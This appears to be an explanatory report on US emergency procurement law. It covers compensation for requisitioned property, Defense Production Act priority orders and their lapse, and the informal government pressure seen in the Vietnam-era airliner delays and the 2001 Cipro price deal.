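Section 18 and the naval law cover firms that fail to fill an order as well as firms that refuse one, so their wording could apply to a plant shut by a strike. But the government must first place an order that the firm then fails to fill, and Truman seized the mills before the steel strike had begun.

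### Pricing what the state takes

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. This usually means market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Market value is less reliable in an emergency, because the government's own need may have driven up the price or price controls may have held it down. The government also sometimes wants property only temporarily. The Supreme Court decided a case on each of these three problems in 1949 and 1950.

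*United States v. Cors* (1949) was about a steam tug that the government requisitioned in October 1942 under a 1936 shipping law. The government offered the owner $9,000, but the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, put the market value at $15,500. Part of the difference arose because the government had made tugs scarce by buying and requisitioning them for the war. The Supreme Court held that the owner could not collect the part of the increase in value caused by the government's own need, and sent the case back.

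The principle is hard to apply. Suppose a tug was worth $8,000 before the war, extra harbour traffic raised its price to $10,000, and the government's search for tugs then raised it to $15,000. The owner should get $10,000, but somebody has to estimate that figure because no market ever showed it separately. The rule also treats owners unevenly, since a neighbour who sold an identical tug to a private buyer the day before would have kept the full $15,000. The defence is that the taxpayer would otherwise pay a premium for scarcity that the government created while fighting a war. In the valve example, if the state's own orders had caused the price to jump from $10 to $50, the rule would spare it most of the increase, and owners would have correspondingly less reason to hold spare stock.

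The War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper in 1944, when the legal ceiling price was 6.63 cents a pound. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the owner sought 22 cents a pound, arguing that pepper keeps for years and that it could have waited for controls to end and sold at a peacetime price. The Court of Claims awarded 15 cents. The Supreme Court held that the ceiling price was just compensation, which came to about $50,000 instead of the $167,000 the company had sought. Nobody else could lawfully have paid more at the time, and compensating the company for the value of waiting would have rewarded holders who kept pepper off the market over those who sold it at the controlled price.

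This decision matters less today. Congress let general price controls lapse in 1953 along with the requisition title, so an owner whose goods the government takes now will usually face no price ceiling. The parties would then argue over how much the government's own demand had raised the market price.

*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) concerned a family business in Omaha, Nebraska. The Army took over its plant in November 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes and kept it, a year at a time, until March 1946. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, plus a sum for damage to the plant and machinery. The company also wanted payment for its lost customers, or "trade routes", which had taken decades to build.

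American courts had generally refused to make the government pay for lost customers. When it takes a shop permanently, the owner can in principle open another and bring the customers along. Justice Frankfurter, writing for a bare majority, thought a temporary taking was different. The Kimball family expected the plant back, so they could not sensibly build another, and meanwhile their customers went elsewhere. The Court held that the company could claim for any loss in the value of its trade routes. The four dissenters argued that the Army had taken a building and its machines and had never wanted the customers, so it should not have to pay for them.

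The majority's reasoning has the odd result that the government can owe compensation for borrowing a plant that it would not owe for buying it. This makes sense from the owner's side, though, because a short interruption may destroy the value of a service business while leaving every machine intact.

### The buyer of the steel

The Kimball company recovered because it owned the plant. Under a case from the First World War, a customer whose supplier the government has commandeered is in a much weaker position.

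Omnia's lawyers argued in the US Supreme Court case *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923) that the company's founders had sold the makings of a steel plate mill to the Allegheny Steel Company of Pittsburgh in May 1917. Allegheny paid $500,000 in cash and the rest as a right to buy 58,000 tons of plate during 1918 for $3,205,000 less than market value. Omnia held the right to 18,000 of those tons and had already resold them all. In October 1917 the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire output of plate for 1918. It ordered the company not to fill Omnia's contract and threatened to take over the whole plant if it tried. Omnia put its loss at $990,000, or $55 a ton.

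The Court gave Omnia nothing. Justice Sutherland accepted that the contract was property and that the government would have had to pay for taking it, but held that the government had taken only the steel. If Allegheny had disobeyed, the government would have enforced its requisition, not Omnia's purchase terms. If the government had failed to pay, Allegheny could have claimed just compensation, not the contract price. The requisition ended the contract by making it impossible to perform, but did not transfer it to anyone. "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things", he wrote. The government also does not pay when a tariff or an embargo ruins a contract.

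Sutherland also gave a practical reason. The government had taken over railroads, shipyards, steel mills and telephone lines during the war, so Omnia's theory would have made it liable for "an appalling number" of contracts for future delivery.

Buyers usually cannot collect from the supplier either. Sutherland cited a 1915 English case in which the state requisitioned wheat that had been sold but not delivered, and the court held that the sellers owed no damages. Section 707 of the original Defense Production Act gave suppliers much the same protection from damages as the wartime Act of 1942 had.

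The practical reason for refusing such claims is stronger than the legal distinction. Omnia had resold its 18,000 tons, and its customers presumably had customers of their own. If each could claim lost profits, one requisition might produce claims worth many times the value of the steel, and no official could estimate the bill before signing the order.

But that argument is stronger against paying for lost profits at the end of a chain than against paying for the discount. Suppose plate sold for $100 a ton and Omnia's contract price was $45. If the government paid Allegheny the market price, Allegheny received $55 a ton more than its contract entitled it to, and also kept the mill equipment that the discount was meant to pay for. If the government paid $45, it kept the $55 itself. Either way, someone else gained exactly what Omnia lost. A court could have made the government pay the market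 price once and divided it between Allegheny and Omnia. Omnia's lawyers compared this to the taking of a rented building, where landlord and tenant both have a claim.

Whether the government has ended a contract or taken it also depends a lot on how officials draft their orders. A year after Omnia, the Court heard the case of the Brooks-Scanlon Corporation, which had a contract for a ship still under construction when the government requisitioned it. In an opinion by Justice Butler, the Court held that the government had stepped into the buyer's place and taken over the contract itself, and so owed the company the contract's value. In both cases, the buyer had a contract for something not yet made, and the government got it instead.

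The paper mill at Niagara Falls that lost its water in 1918 won compensation where Omnia did not, because it owned its water right.

Owners can also lose their claims if they cooperate before the government formally orders them to. The owners of the ship Betsy Ross sued the government over a wartime contract to carry ore, which they had lost after dealing with the Shipping Board, the government's wartime shipping agency. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Sanford, found that the Board had never requisitioned the ship or the contract. It held that the owners' own acts had made the voyage impossible and that the government owed them nothing.

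## How an American priority order works

The US government rarely seizes steel mills, but it routinely puts its own orders ahead of other customers' by giving them a priority rating. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client note from the law firm Haynes Boone, cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Federal agencies placed more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or about 360,000 a year. The total is probably much higher, because contractors that receive a rated order must also rate the orders they place with their own suppliers.

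### What section 101 allows

These orders rest on section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act, which contains both the priority power and the power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The priority power also covers contracts between two private firms, such as a missile maker and its circuit board supplier, as Levin (2025) explains in the House subcommittee testimony *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. It does not cover employment contracts, so a president cannot use it to make people work.

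Congress added "services" to the allocation power only in 1991. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) contains the Commerce Department's current definitions, which are broad. Materials include components and finished products, as well as technical information and services "ancillary to the use" of them. Facilities include nearly any building and services related to its use, but not farms, churches or private homes. Services include any effort needed to develop, produce, distribute or use an industrial resource.

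The threshold for using these powers is low. Subsection (a) does not require an emergency or a shortage, and "national defense" now also covers homeland security, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

### When the President must find a shortage

Under subsection (b), the President may not use section 101 "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. He must also find that defence needs cannot be met another way without disrupting normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

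The statute requires these findings only when the government controls the general distribution of a good. An order for 50 pumps affects one pump maker's schedule and does not control the general distribution of pumps. Some summaries treat the findings as a condition of every use, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) does in describing current law, but the statute does not support that reading. Congress wrote the broader condition when it wanted one, in subsection (c), on energy, which requires the President to make findings before he can "require priority performance of contracts or orders" at all.

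The history also supports the narrower reading. Congress added subsection (b) in 1952. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the 1953 amendment kept the powers for defence production but generally ended them for the civilian market, except where shortages would cause hardship. The Commerce Department's rules in *Allocation Actions* (eCFR, 2026) require the findings, which the President must approve, only for an allocation that controls a civilian market.

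Subsection (b) also mentions only "material", not services or facilities. Read literally, it would let a president control the general distribution of a service without making either finding. A court might not accept that reading, since the regulation counts some services as materials.

An order published in August 2026 relied on these findings. It covers tungsten scrap and black mass, which is shredded lithium-ion battery scrap containing valuable metals. On 30 July the President found that certain recoverable minerals were scarce and essential to national defence. A week later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the priorities system, published the order. From 27 August, according to Baker McKenzie, Americans who sell these materials could sell them only to US persons unless the bureau granted an exception. The order lasts a year. It needed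 the findings because it affects every sale in the market, and in practice it works much like an export ban. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026) adds that exporters need permission under the order as well as any ordinary export licence.

That order is a directive, one of the regulation's three forms of allocation. A directive requires a firm to do something or stop doing it. A set-aside makes a firm reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. An allotment caps the amount of a material, service or facility that may go to a particular use, much as the Controlled Materials Plan did with copper.

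The bureau may allocate only when priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would severely disrupt normal economic activity for a long time. It must first write a plan setting out the quantities, the duration and the effect on the civilian market. It may not ration goods at the retail level or make any firm give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

### Who can place a rated order

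The President rarely uses section 101 personally. A 2012 executive order delegated the power to six cabinet secretaries by type of resource: Agriculture for food, Energy for energy, Health and Human Services for health resources, Transportation for civil transport, Defense for water, and Commerce for everything else, including most manufactured goods. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must determine in writing that a programme promotes the national defence before anyone can rate orders for it.

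Commerce exercises its share of the priority authority through a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) substantially rewrote that regulation. The system lets five agencies rate their own orders for industrial goods: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. Most ratings are for military purposes, but after the hurricanes of 2017 the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated contracts and orders in about three months, partly to restore electricity.

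The Defense Department both certifies military programmes and rates the orders for them. The Army and Navy had similar freedom in 1942, when nearly every order ended up with the top rating. The arrangement causes less trouble in peacetime, because inflated ratings matter only when rated orders exceed what suppliers can make.

### What the order contains and how a supplier answers

A rated order needs four elements:

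1. A priority rating, which combines a grade and a programme code. DO is the ordinary grade and DX the higher one. In DX-A2, for example, A2 stands for missiles and space.
2. A specific delivery date. "As soon as possible" does not count.
3. The signature of someone with authority to place rated orders.
4. A statement that the order is rated and that the supplier must follow the regulation.

The supplier must answer in writing within 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and must give reasons for a refusal. An order for emergency preparedness can set a limit as short as six hours if a disaster has occurred, or 12 hours if one is imminent.

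A supplier must generally accept a rated order. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) requires it to refuse a delivery date it cannot meet and to offer the earliest date it can. A conflict with unrated or lower-rated orders it has already accepted does not justify a refusal. The supplier must also refuse a DO date that would interfere with any rated order it has already accepted, or a DX date that would interfere with an accepted DX order.

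This rule removes one defect of the wartime ratings. In the copper example, some buyers with top-rated orders discovered the shortage only when nothing arrived. Under the present rules, the mill would refuse part of those orders for this quarter and offer delivery in the next, so the buyers would learn of the delay within weeks. But among orders of the same grade, an early buyer still has an advantage over an urgent one.

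A supplier may choose to refuse in five cases, provided it does not discriminate among customers:

- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its output, that it sold in that time, whichever is greater.
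- The buyer is a private firm that makes the item itself.
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce Department rule or order under the same laws.

The statute covers anyone "capable" of the work, but under the regulation a firm can ordinarily decline an order for a product it has never made, even if it could make it. The department can direct otherwise.

### Three orders and room for two

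Suppose a factory makes one batch of power units a month and has free slots in May and June. On 1 March a railway signal company orders a batch due on 31 May. On 10 March an aircraft contractor sends a DO order for a batch due by 30 June. The factory schedules the railway batch for May and the aircraft batch for June, so both customers will get their units on time.

On 2 April a missile contractor sends a DX order for a batch by 30 June. Three customers now want two slots, and the factory cannot use either earlier order as a reason to refuse. It must change its schedule, but only as far as the rated delivery dates require. Both rated batches fit into May and June, so the railway batch moves to July. The factory would have to divert the railway company's units even if they were ready to ship.

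On 20 April a second aircraft contractor sends a DO order, also for 30 June. Rated work already fills June, so the factory must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. That is the end of July, because the factory cannot treat the unrated railway batch as a reason for delay.

| Slot | Before the DX order | After the DX order | After the second DO order |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Railway | Aircraft (DO) | Aircraft (DO) |
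| June | Aircraft (DO) | Missile (DX) | Missile (DX) |
| July | Free | Railway | Second aircraft contractor (DO) |
| August | Free | Free | Railway |

The railway company ordered first and will now get its units three months late. The rules on priority orders do not limit how often a factory may postpone the same unrated order.

In this example the DX grade does not delay the first aircraft contractor's batch, because both rated batches can be on time. If the factory lost its May slot to a breakdown, the missile batch would take June because of its DX grade, and the first aircraft batch would slip to July. The factory would have to tell the aircraft contractor at once, and confirm any spoken notice in writing within one working day. Both DO orders would then need the July slot. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives preference to the one with the earlier delivery date, so the second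 aircraft contractor would wait until August. Only if the delivery dates were the same would preference go to the order received first.

### Passing the rating on

The factory must put the same DX-A2 rating on its orders for the transformers and semiconductors it needs to build the missile batch, and its suppliers must put the rating on their own orders, a requirement called flow-down. The bureau's 2024 amendments let firms leave the rating off orders below $125,000, a figure tied to a federal purchasing threshold.

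Flow-down is narrower than it was in 1941. The rating now covers what the firm builds into the rated product, and maintenance and operating supplies under a separate code. A firm that combines rated and ordinary quantities in one purchase order must say which are rated, and it must cancel the order or the rating if it no longer needs the goods. If it cannot buy parts in time, it must use its own stock, which it may then replace with a rated order within 90 days. The rules also cover deliveries between divisions of the same company, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability of this part and official actions* (2026).

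The automatic flow-down does not cover some purchases. Under eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance* (2026), a contractor must request authority to rate its orders for production machinery, plant expansion, or computers that it will not use as production items. A firm can also use this procedure, called special priorities assistance, if it cannot find a supplier or has conflicting rated orders. The applicant must show an urgent need and a reasonable effort to solve the problem itself. Officials may turn away a firm that wants a lower price, a competitive advantage, or delivery before it needs the goods.

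Special assistance also covers unrated orders that support an approved programme. The railway company could argue that its signals protect critical infrastructure and request its own rating. This may help a displaced customer more than a complaint would. But if enough displaced customers get ratings, the ratings begin to lose their value, as they did in 1942.

A firm can request an exception from the rules and appeal a refusal. The Act makes a wilful violation a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Congress set the same maximum in 1942, when $10,000 was worth far more. Today, the prison term and the risk of losing government business probably deter most suppliers more than the fine does.

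### Price and the displaced customer

A supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one or impose different terms. When the bureau amended the regulation in 2024, it confirmed that suppliers also need not offer rated orders lower prices or better terms. The British rules of 1916 controlled prices as well as priority, while the American system relies on the prices agreed between the supplier and its other customers. This is harder to apply to a product nobody else buys, and the buyer and supplier then have to negotiate a price.

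The railway company bears most of the cost. Section 707 of the Act protects the factory from the company's claim for late delivery by ruling out damages and penalties for any act or failure to act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with the Act's rules and orders. Suing the government would probably fail too, because the railway company is in much the same position as Omnia in 1917, with its contract delayed by the government but not taken over.

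The word "indirectly" broadens the shield, so it should cover the factory's choice to postpone the railway batch, even though no official named that batch. But the shield depends on compliance with something issued under the Act. A factory would have a weaker defence if it postponed the batch for longer than the rated orders required, or if it put the Army first after a telephone call, with no rated order.

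### Suppliers abroad

Under the regulation, priority ratings have "no legal authority outside of the United States". The rules apply to transactions in the states, territories and possessions, regardless of who owns the supplier. A German-owned factory in Ohio must therefore accept a rated order, but it cannot use the rating to compel its parent company's plant in Germany to supply a part.

The Defense Department has tried to fill this gap with security of supply arrangements, under which it can request priority delivery from firms in 16 countries: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Germany and Taiwan are not on the list. The regulation calls this help "informal assistance". A Japanese supplier that serves its other customers first does not break American law.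 If it moves the American order forward, section 707 is unlikely to protect it in a Japanese court from another customer's claim for late delivery.

An allied buyer sponsored by its own government can apply through the Defense Department for authority to place a rated order with an American firm, which then has to accept it. Canada has closer ties to the American system, and its public works department can arrange for Canadian suppliers to place rated orders in the United States for the materials they need.

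### The lapse of 2025

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers, including section 101, lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress did not renew the Act in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) dates the lapse to October and November. A four-month renewal then extended the Act to 30 January 2026, and the annual defence law extended it again to 30 September 2026.

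A lapse does not release suppliers from the rated orders they have already accepted. Under Section 717, expiry does not affect the "carrying out" of contracts made under the Act beforehand. The liability shield has no expiry date, so a factory that continues to prioritize a rated order is still protected. But Haynes Boone concluded that agencies could not issue new rated contracts, or add ratings to existing unrated ones, until Congress acted.

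Many federal contracts fix terms in advance and leave quantities to later orders. Haynes Boone thinks agencies can arguably keep placing rated orders under such contracts during a lapse, since those orders only carry out an existing agreement. But when such a contract has no specific delivery dates, the regulation treats each purchase order as rated from the day the supplier receives it, not from the date of the original contract. A supplier could therefore argue that an order placed during the lapse was new.

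Two powers continue during a lapse of the Defense Production Act. A 1975 law preserves the energy power in subsection (c) even if the rest of section 101 expires. The priorities regulation also relies partly on section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which has no expiry date. President Bush issued an order delegating the ordering powers under section 18 and two other laws in January 1991, during the previous lapse, which is probably why he needed it. Section 18 covers only goods exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme, so it could not support a rated order for hurricane repairs.

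Most of the Defense Production Act will lapse again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, either in another stopgap spending law or separately. The stopgap law for the 2027 fiscal year moved the expiry date from 30 September, in a section printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, when the House took up the Senate's version. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), an update from the law firm Akin dated 3 December, still lists 11 December as the end of the stopgap law. By then, the White House budget office had sent Congress its requests for another stopgap law, to run until 31 March.

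### The House bill

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031 and narrow Title I. The President could use the priority power only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under the main federal disaster law, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

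An ordinary rated order today requires only an approved programme, so the bill would introduce an emergency test for hundreds of thousands of routine orders a year. The mistaken reading of subsection (b), that every rated order already requires a finding of scarcity and hardship, makes the bill seem to add only one condition to an already narrow power.

How much the test would restrict presidents depends on how courts read the word "address". Many declared national emergencies are in force at any time, and most support sanctions against foreign governments or groups. The Defense Department could probably connect an order for missile parts to one of them, but it might struggle to connect a routine order of aircraft tyres.

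## Airliners, antibiotics and reserve aircraft: what an unused power does

A rated order puts the rating, delivery date and signature in writing. Officials can often get the same result with a telephone call, because the supplier knows that an order could follow. For this reason, American aircraft firms put military work ahead of airliners during the Vietnam War. In 2001 the drug company Bayer nearly halved the price of an antibiotic after a cabinet secretary threatened to override its patent. This saves officials time, but displaced customers have no document to challenge. Firms that expect the state to take their goods cheaply also have less reason to keep spare stock.

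### Ninety late airliners

In 1965, after five years of financial decline, Eastern Air Lines began ordering jets from the Douglas Aircraft Company to replace its last propeller aircraft. Eight contracts covered 99 aircraft at a cost of about half a billion dollars and set a delivery month for each. Ninety of the aircraft arrived late, by about 80 days on average, according to the Fifth Circuit's 1976 ruling in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*.

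Douglas blamed the Vietnam War. Since the Korean War, airliners had carried the same DO rating as military aircraft, so their makers got scarce metal and parts before less essential industries did. As the American build-up in Vietnam accelerated, military aircraft and airliners competed for the same engines and landing gear with equal ratings. The Defense Department could ask for a higher DX rating each time orders conflicted, but that took weeks. By the end of 1965, the department wanted airliners to lose their rating.

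Airlines and manufacturers fought the proposal, and the department withdrew it. In return, the manufacturers apparently agreed to put particular military orders first whenever officials asked. In a July 1966 letter, Farris Bryant, who ran the White House office in charge of priorities, endorsed the arrangement and asked the Commerce Secretary to back it with formal directives where needed. Officials told individual firms that they would receive such a directive if they refused.

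The firms complied. Pratt & Whitney, the only company supplying Douglas with engines, sped up its military work, and one of its executives testified that it did so to keep the rating on its commercial orders. Gerald Lynch, who ran the landing gear maker Menasco, called the Douglas programme his company's most important. He testified that serving Douglas first would have paid better, but he believed the law gave him no choice.

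Douglas ran so short of cash in 1966 that its creditors insisted on a merger, and it became part of McDonnell Douglas the next year. Eastern sued the merged company in 1970. The trial judge let the jury excuse only delays that came from written ratings or directives, and the jury found that none of the 7,426 days of delay qualified. The judgment came to $24.6 million with interest. Eastern's expert estimated that the airline had lost $23.4 million in profits, while the manufacturer's expert thought it had saved at least $1.3 million by getting its aircraft late.

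### When a request counts as an order

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that then covered the South from Texas to Florida, threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. Judge Ainsworth gave two separate grounds for excusing delays that the informal requests caused.

One was the contract, which excused Douglas for delays due to "any act of government, governmental priorities" and similar causes beyond its control. Eastern replied that the government could obtain priority only through its published regulations, so a request outside them was not an act of government. Ainsworth answered with cases going back to the First World War, in which courts had cared more about whether the compulsion was real than about its form. In one, a mill had supplied the army under what looked like an ordinary contract, but the court treated it as a compulsory order because the mill understood that it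 could not refuse.

The other ground was section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which shields firms from liability for complying with an "order" but does not define the word. The shield covers even invalid orders, so Eastern's reading would have protected a firm that obeyed an unlawful written order but made a firm pay damages for obeying a polite request backed by a lawful power. Ainsworth found nothing in the Act or its history that required this. At the 1950 hearings on the Act, the Commerce Secretary had told Congress that officials would try voluntary methods first and keep the compulsory powers as a "big stick".

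Eastern's best argument was that its aircraft had the same rating as the military's, so officials were breaking their own rules. Ainsworth replied that the rating served defence policy and gave Eastern no enforceable right. The suppliers had nothing to gain by resisting, because Bryant could have removed the rating and the Commerce Department could have overridden it with a directive.

The result is fair to the suppliers, who would otherwise have had to choose between defying a government directive and being sued. It's much harder on Eastern. A formal change of rating would have required a public decision, which the airlines could have opposed, as they had done successfully a few months earlier. The informal arrangement caused most of the same delay without giving them a decision to oppose.

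Informal priority also makes it harder to prove what caused a delay. Douglas had management troubles, and Eastern argued that these had caused the delays. With a written rated order, a court can see which order went first and roughly how many days it took up. In this case the jury would have had to work that out from witnesses' memories of conversations seven years earlier. The appeal judges left the question of how much of the delay was due to the war for the new trial.

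It is uncertain how far the ruling protects a supplier today. Ainsworth excused delays caused by requests that were part of an announced policy the whole industry accepted, and the officials behind them could have issued formal orders. A request from one procurement officer acting alone would be a weaker excuse. Protection also depends on the contract's wording, because Ainsworth held that a delay the contract specifically lists does not have to be unforeseeable to be excused. This helped Douglas a lot, because Eastern signed two of the contracts in October 1967, when the war was no longer a surprise and 44 aircraft were already late.

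### Cipro at 95 cents

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Bayer, a German company, sold the antibiotic ciprofloxacin as Cipro and held the American patent on it until 2003. The American government already had 18.6 million doses and wanted enough antibiotics to treat 12 million people.

The Defense Production Act does not mention patents, so any threat to the patent had to come from outside it. Since 1910, another federal law has let the government use a patented invention without the owner's permission, leaving the owner to sue for compensation. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, talked about asking Congress to act instead.

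The trade journalist Paul Holmes (2001) reconstructed the negotiations from interviews with Bayer executives. Thompson first asked for 100 million tablets on 15 October. The next day Bayer confirmed that it could supply them, and Senator Charles Schumer publicly called on the government to override the patent. On 18 October Thompson mentioned overriding the patent to Helge Wehmeier, the head of Bayer's American business. On 23 October Thompson told a congressional hearing that "the price is the question, not the supply", according to the law firm Reed Smith (2001). BioCentury's *Bayer to sell U.S. discounted Cipro* (2001) reported that he also said he would seek to strip Bayer of the patent unless it offered a substantial discount. Thompson and Wehmeier met later that day and agreed a price in less than ten minutes.

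| Cipro for the federal government | Price per tablet |
|---|---|
| Earlier price | $1.83 |
| Earlier price in bulk | $1.77 |
| Bayer's offer on 23 October | $1.00 |
| Agreed price, first 100 million tablets | $0.95 |
| Option on a second 100 million | $0.85 |
| Option on a third 100 million | $0.75 |

The contract prices come from the health department's press release (HHS, 2001), which doesn't mention the patent. The earlier prices match those in KFF Health News' *Bayer Agrees to Sell Cipro to Federal Government*, which gives the old bulk discount as 6 cents. The bulk price therefore fell by 82 cents, or 46 percent, saving the government $82 million on the first order.

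Bayer would probably have given part of that discount without any threat, because the order equalled about five months of its normal output and most sellers cut their price for a customer that large. But the old bulk discount was only 6 cents, and the contract's options take off 10 cents for each further 100 million tablets. If those figures are a guide to how much Bayer discounted for quantity, the size of the order explains perhaps a fifth of the price cut.

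Bayer had other reasons to settle. It had already more than tripled production, so it had a lot of tablets to sell, and a newspaper column had called it a war profiteer. Thompson also had the ordinary leverage of a buyer with alternatives, because he could buy other antibiotics and the department planned for Cipro to make up only about a tenth of the reserve.

The best evidence that the threat mattered is the price Bayer agreed to, 95 cents. The Canadian generic drug maker Apotex was selling ciprofloxacin to its government for 95 American cents, according to a price list that CBG Network (2001), a group that campaigns against Bayer, revised two days before the deal. California Healthline's *Bayer Agrees to Lower Price of Cipro After Thompson Demand* reports that Thompson had publicly demanded that Bayer match the generic makers' prices. A quantity discount would have matched Apotex's price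 exactly only by coincidence. The threat was also part of the bargain, because the department agreed in return not to use its power over the patent, according to Relias Media's *HHS reaches deal with Bayer on Cipro*.

Bayer's executives told Holmes that they had volunteered the offer of a dollar. That may well be true, but by then they had heard a week of calls to override the company's patent. The threat probably accounts for most of the discount, though nobody can fully separate its effect from that of the bad publicity, since those calls made up much of the publicity.

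Bayer did not obviously lose from the deal. It remained the only legal American supplier until the patent expired, and the three orders would have brought in $255 million if the government had used both options. Pink Sheet's *The Bully Pulpit in Action*, a commentary in a drug industry newsletter, treats the deal as an example of a negotiation that benefited the manufacturer.

### What a threat is worth

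Bayer and the landing gear makers faced a similar calculation. A supplier that thinks it might receive an order will concede at most the probability of the order multiplied by its cost to the supplier.

Suppose a tablet costs 40 cents to make and its patent owner sells it for $2. The government wants 100 million tablets, which would earn the owner $160 million in profit, but says it may buy copies from a generic maker at $1 instead. If the owner thinks there is a 50 percent chance of this, refusing to negotiate costs it $80 million on average. It will therefore accept any price down to $1.20, which would still earn it $80 million.

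The 50 percent chance depends mainly on what overriding the patent would cost the government. Copies would save it $100 million, but it would have to wait for the generic maker to start production, fight a lawsuit and explain itself to trading partners. If those costs came to $40 million, overriding the patent would leave the government $60 million better off than paying $2. If they came to $130 million, it would be $30 million worse off and wouldn't do it. An owner who thinks the two equally likely will put the chance at 50 percent.

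A government with the lower costs would pay up to $1.40 a tablet before it preferred to act, so any price between $1.20 and $1.40 suits both sides. A government with the higher costs is bluffing, but it gets the same discount as long as the owner can't tell. Each empty threat makes the next one less effective. After a few, the owner might put the chance that the government will act at 10 percent, and would then cut its price by no more than 16 cents.

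Compensation weakens the government's threat to take property. If a court would award the owner $60 million after an override, the owner would lose $60 million less, and the government's cost of acting would rise from $40 million to $100 million. That increase cancels the government's entire saving, and the owner no longer has a reason to concede anything. The threat lowers the price only when the owner expects to be paid late or too little.

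For Cipro, the missing number is what a tablet cost Bayer to make. If we guess 20 cents, Bayer would have made a $157 million profit on the order at the old price, and a 52 percent chance of losing the order would explain the whole $82 million discount. If Bayer also feared losing another $100 million through cheaper sales elsewhere, a 32 percent chance of losing both would be enough.

Canada's experience shows that acting can be expensive. That October it ordered about 900,000 generic tablets from Apotex despite Bayer's patent, then backed down within days after Bayer promised to deliver more tablets at $1.30 each. BioCentury's *Canada reverses course on Cipro* reports that the government still had to pay Apotex for tablets the company would not make. Washington also had a diplomatic reason for caution. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A Battered Bayer Opts Out of a Fight Over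 Its Cipro Patent* notes that Washington's threat to override the patent appeared to contradict its position on patents shortly before international talks in Qatar.

The aircraft suppliers gave way for the same reason, but lost much less by it. Pratt & Whitney risked losing the rating on all its commercial work if it refused, while letting a military engine go first mostly hurt the airlines. Bayer's concession came out of its own profits. Officials should therefore expect less resistance when a supplier can pass the loss on to its customers, though these may be the cases where someone ought to resist.

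### Why firms stop keeping stocks

A threat can also change what firms do years before an emergency. Suppose a firm can buy a filter for $10 and store it for a year for $2. At the end of a normal year, the filter is worth $8. If there is an emergency, which has a 10 percent chance, it is worth $80. The expected value is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 80, or $15.20, which is more than the $12 cost of buying and storing the filter, so the firm stocks some filters.

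Now suppose the firm expects the state to take the filters in an emergency and pay $15 each. The expected value of a filter falls to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 15, or $8.70, so nobody stores filters and the state has none to requisition. Even if the firm expects seizure in only half of all emergencies, the expected value is $11.95, still slightly too little to make storage worthwhile.

| In an emergency, the state | Expected value to the firm | Does the firm store? |
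|---|---|---|
| Lets the firm sell at $80 | $15.20 | Yes |
| Takes the filter and pays $15 | $8.70 | No |
| Takes the filter and pays $48 | $12.00 | It breaks even |
| Takes the filter and pays $15, after paying a yearly fee of $3.30 | $12.00 | It breaks even |

Those who favour fair payment point to the third row. If the state pays at least $48 for each filter it requisitions, firms will still store them. A filter costs $12 to buy and store, so a $48 payment gives the firm a gain of $36 in the tenth year, which only offsets its $4 loss in each of the nine normal years. The payment still looks like profiteering to the public because it is four times that cost. If many firms stored filters, competition would also push the emergency price down from $80 towards $48.

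A state that promises $48 per filter has a reason to break the promise once the emergency arrives, because the filters already exist and it can save $33 on each by paying $15. Firms know this in advance, so the promise has little effect unless a court or a contract can enforce it.

The economists Wright and Williams started from the same difficulty in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions* (1982). They argue that a government should store oil itself only if something distorts the private market, such as a price ceiling that the government cannot rule out in future. Traders who fear the ceiling store too little. In their model, a public stock can make up for much of the harm. The question was practical at the time, since GAO, Congress's audit agency, had found in 1981 that the government had no plan for managing private oil stocks in a shortage and that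 its legal authority to do so was about to expire.

*Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry* used a model of the oil market to test a common worry about public stocks, that private firms will buy whatever the state releases and hold it for a higher price. In the model, private firms built up large stocks during a disruption but did not absorb the public releases. Both papers rely on models of oil, so they support the direction of the effect but give little idea of how many masks or spare chips firms choose not to keep.

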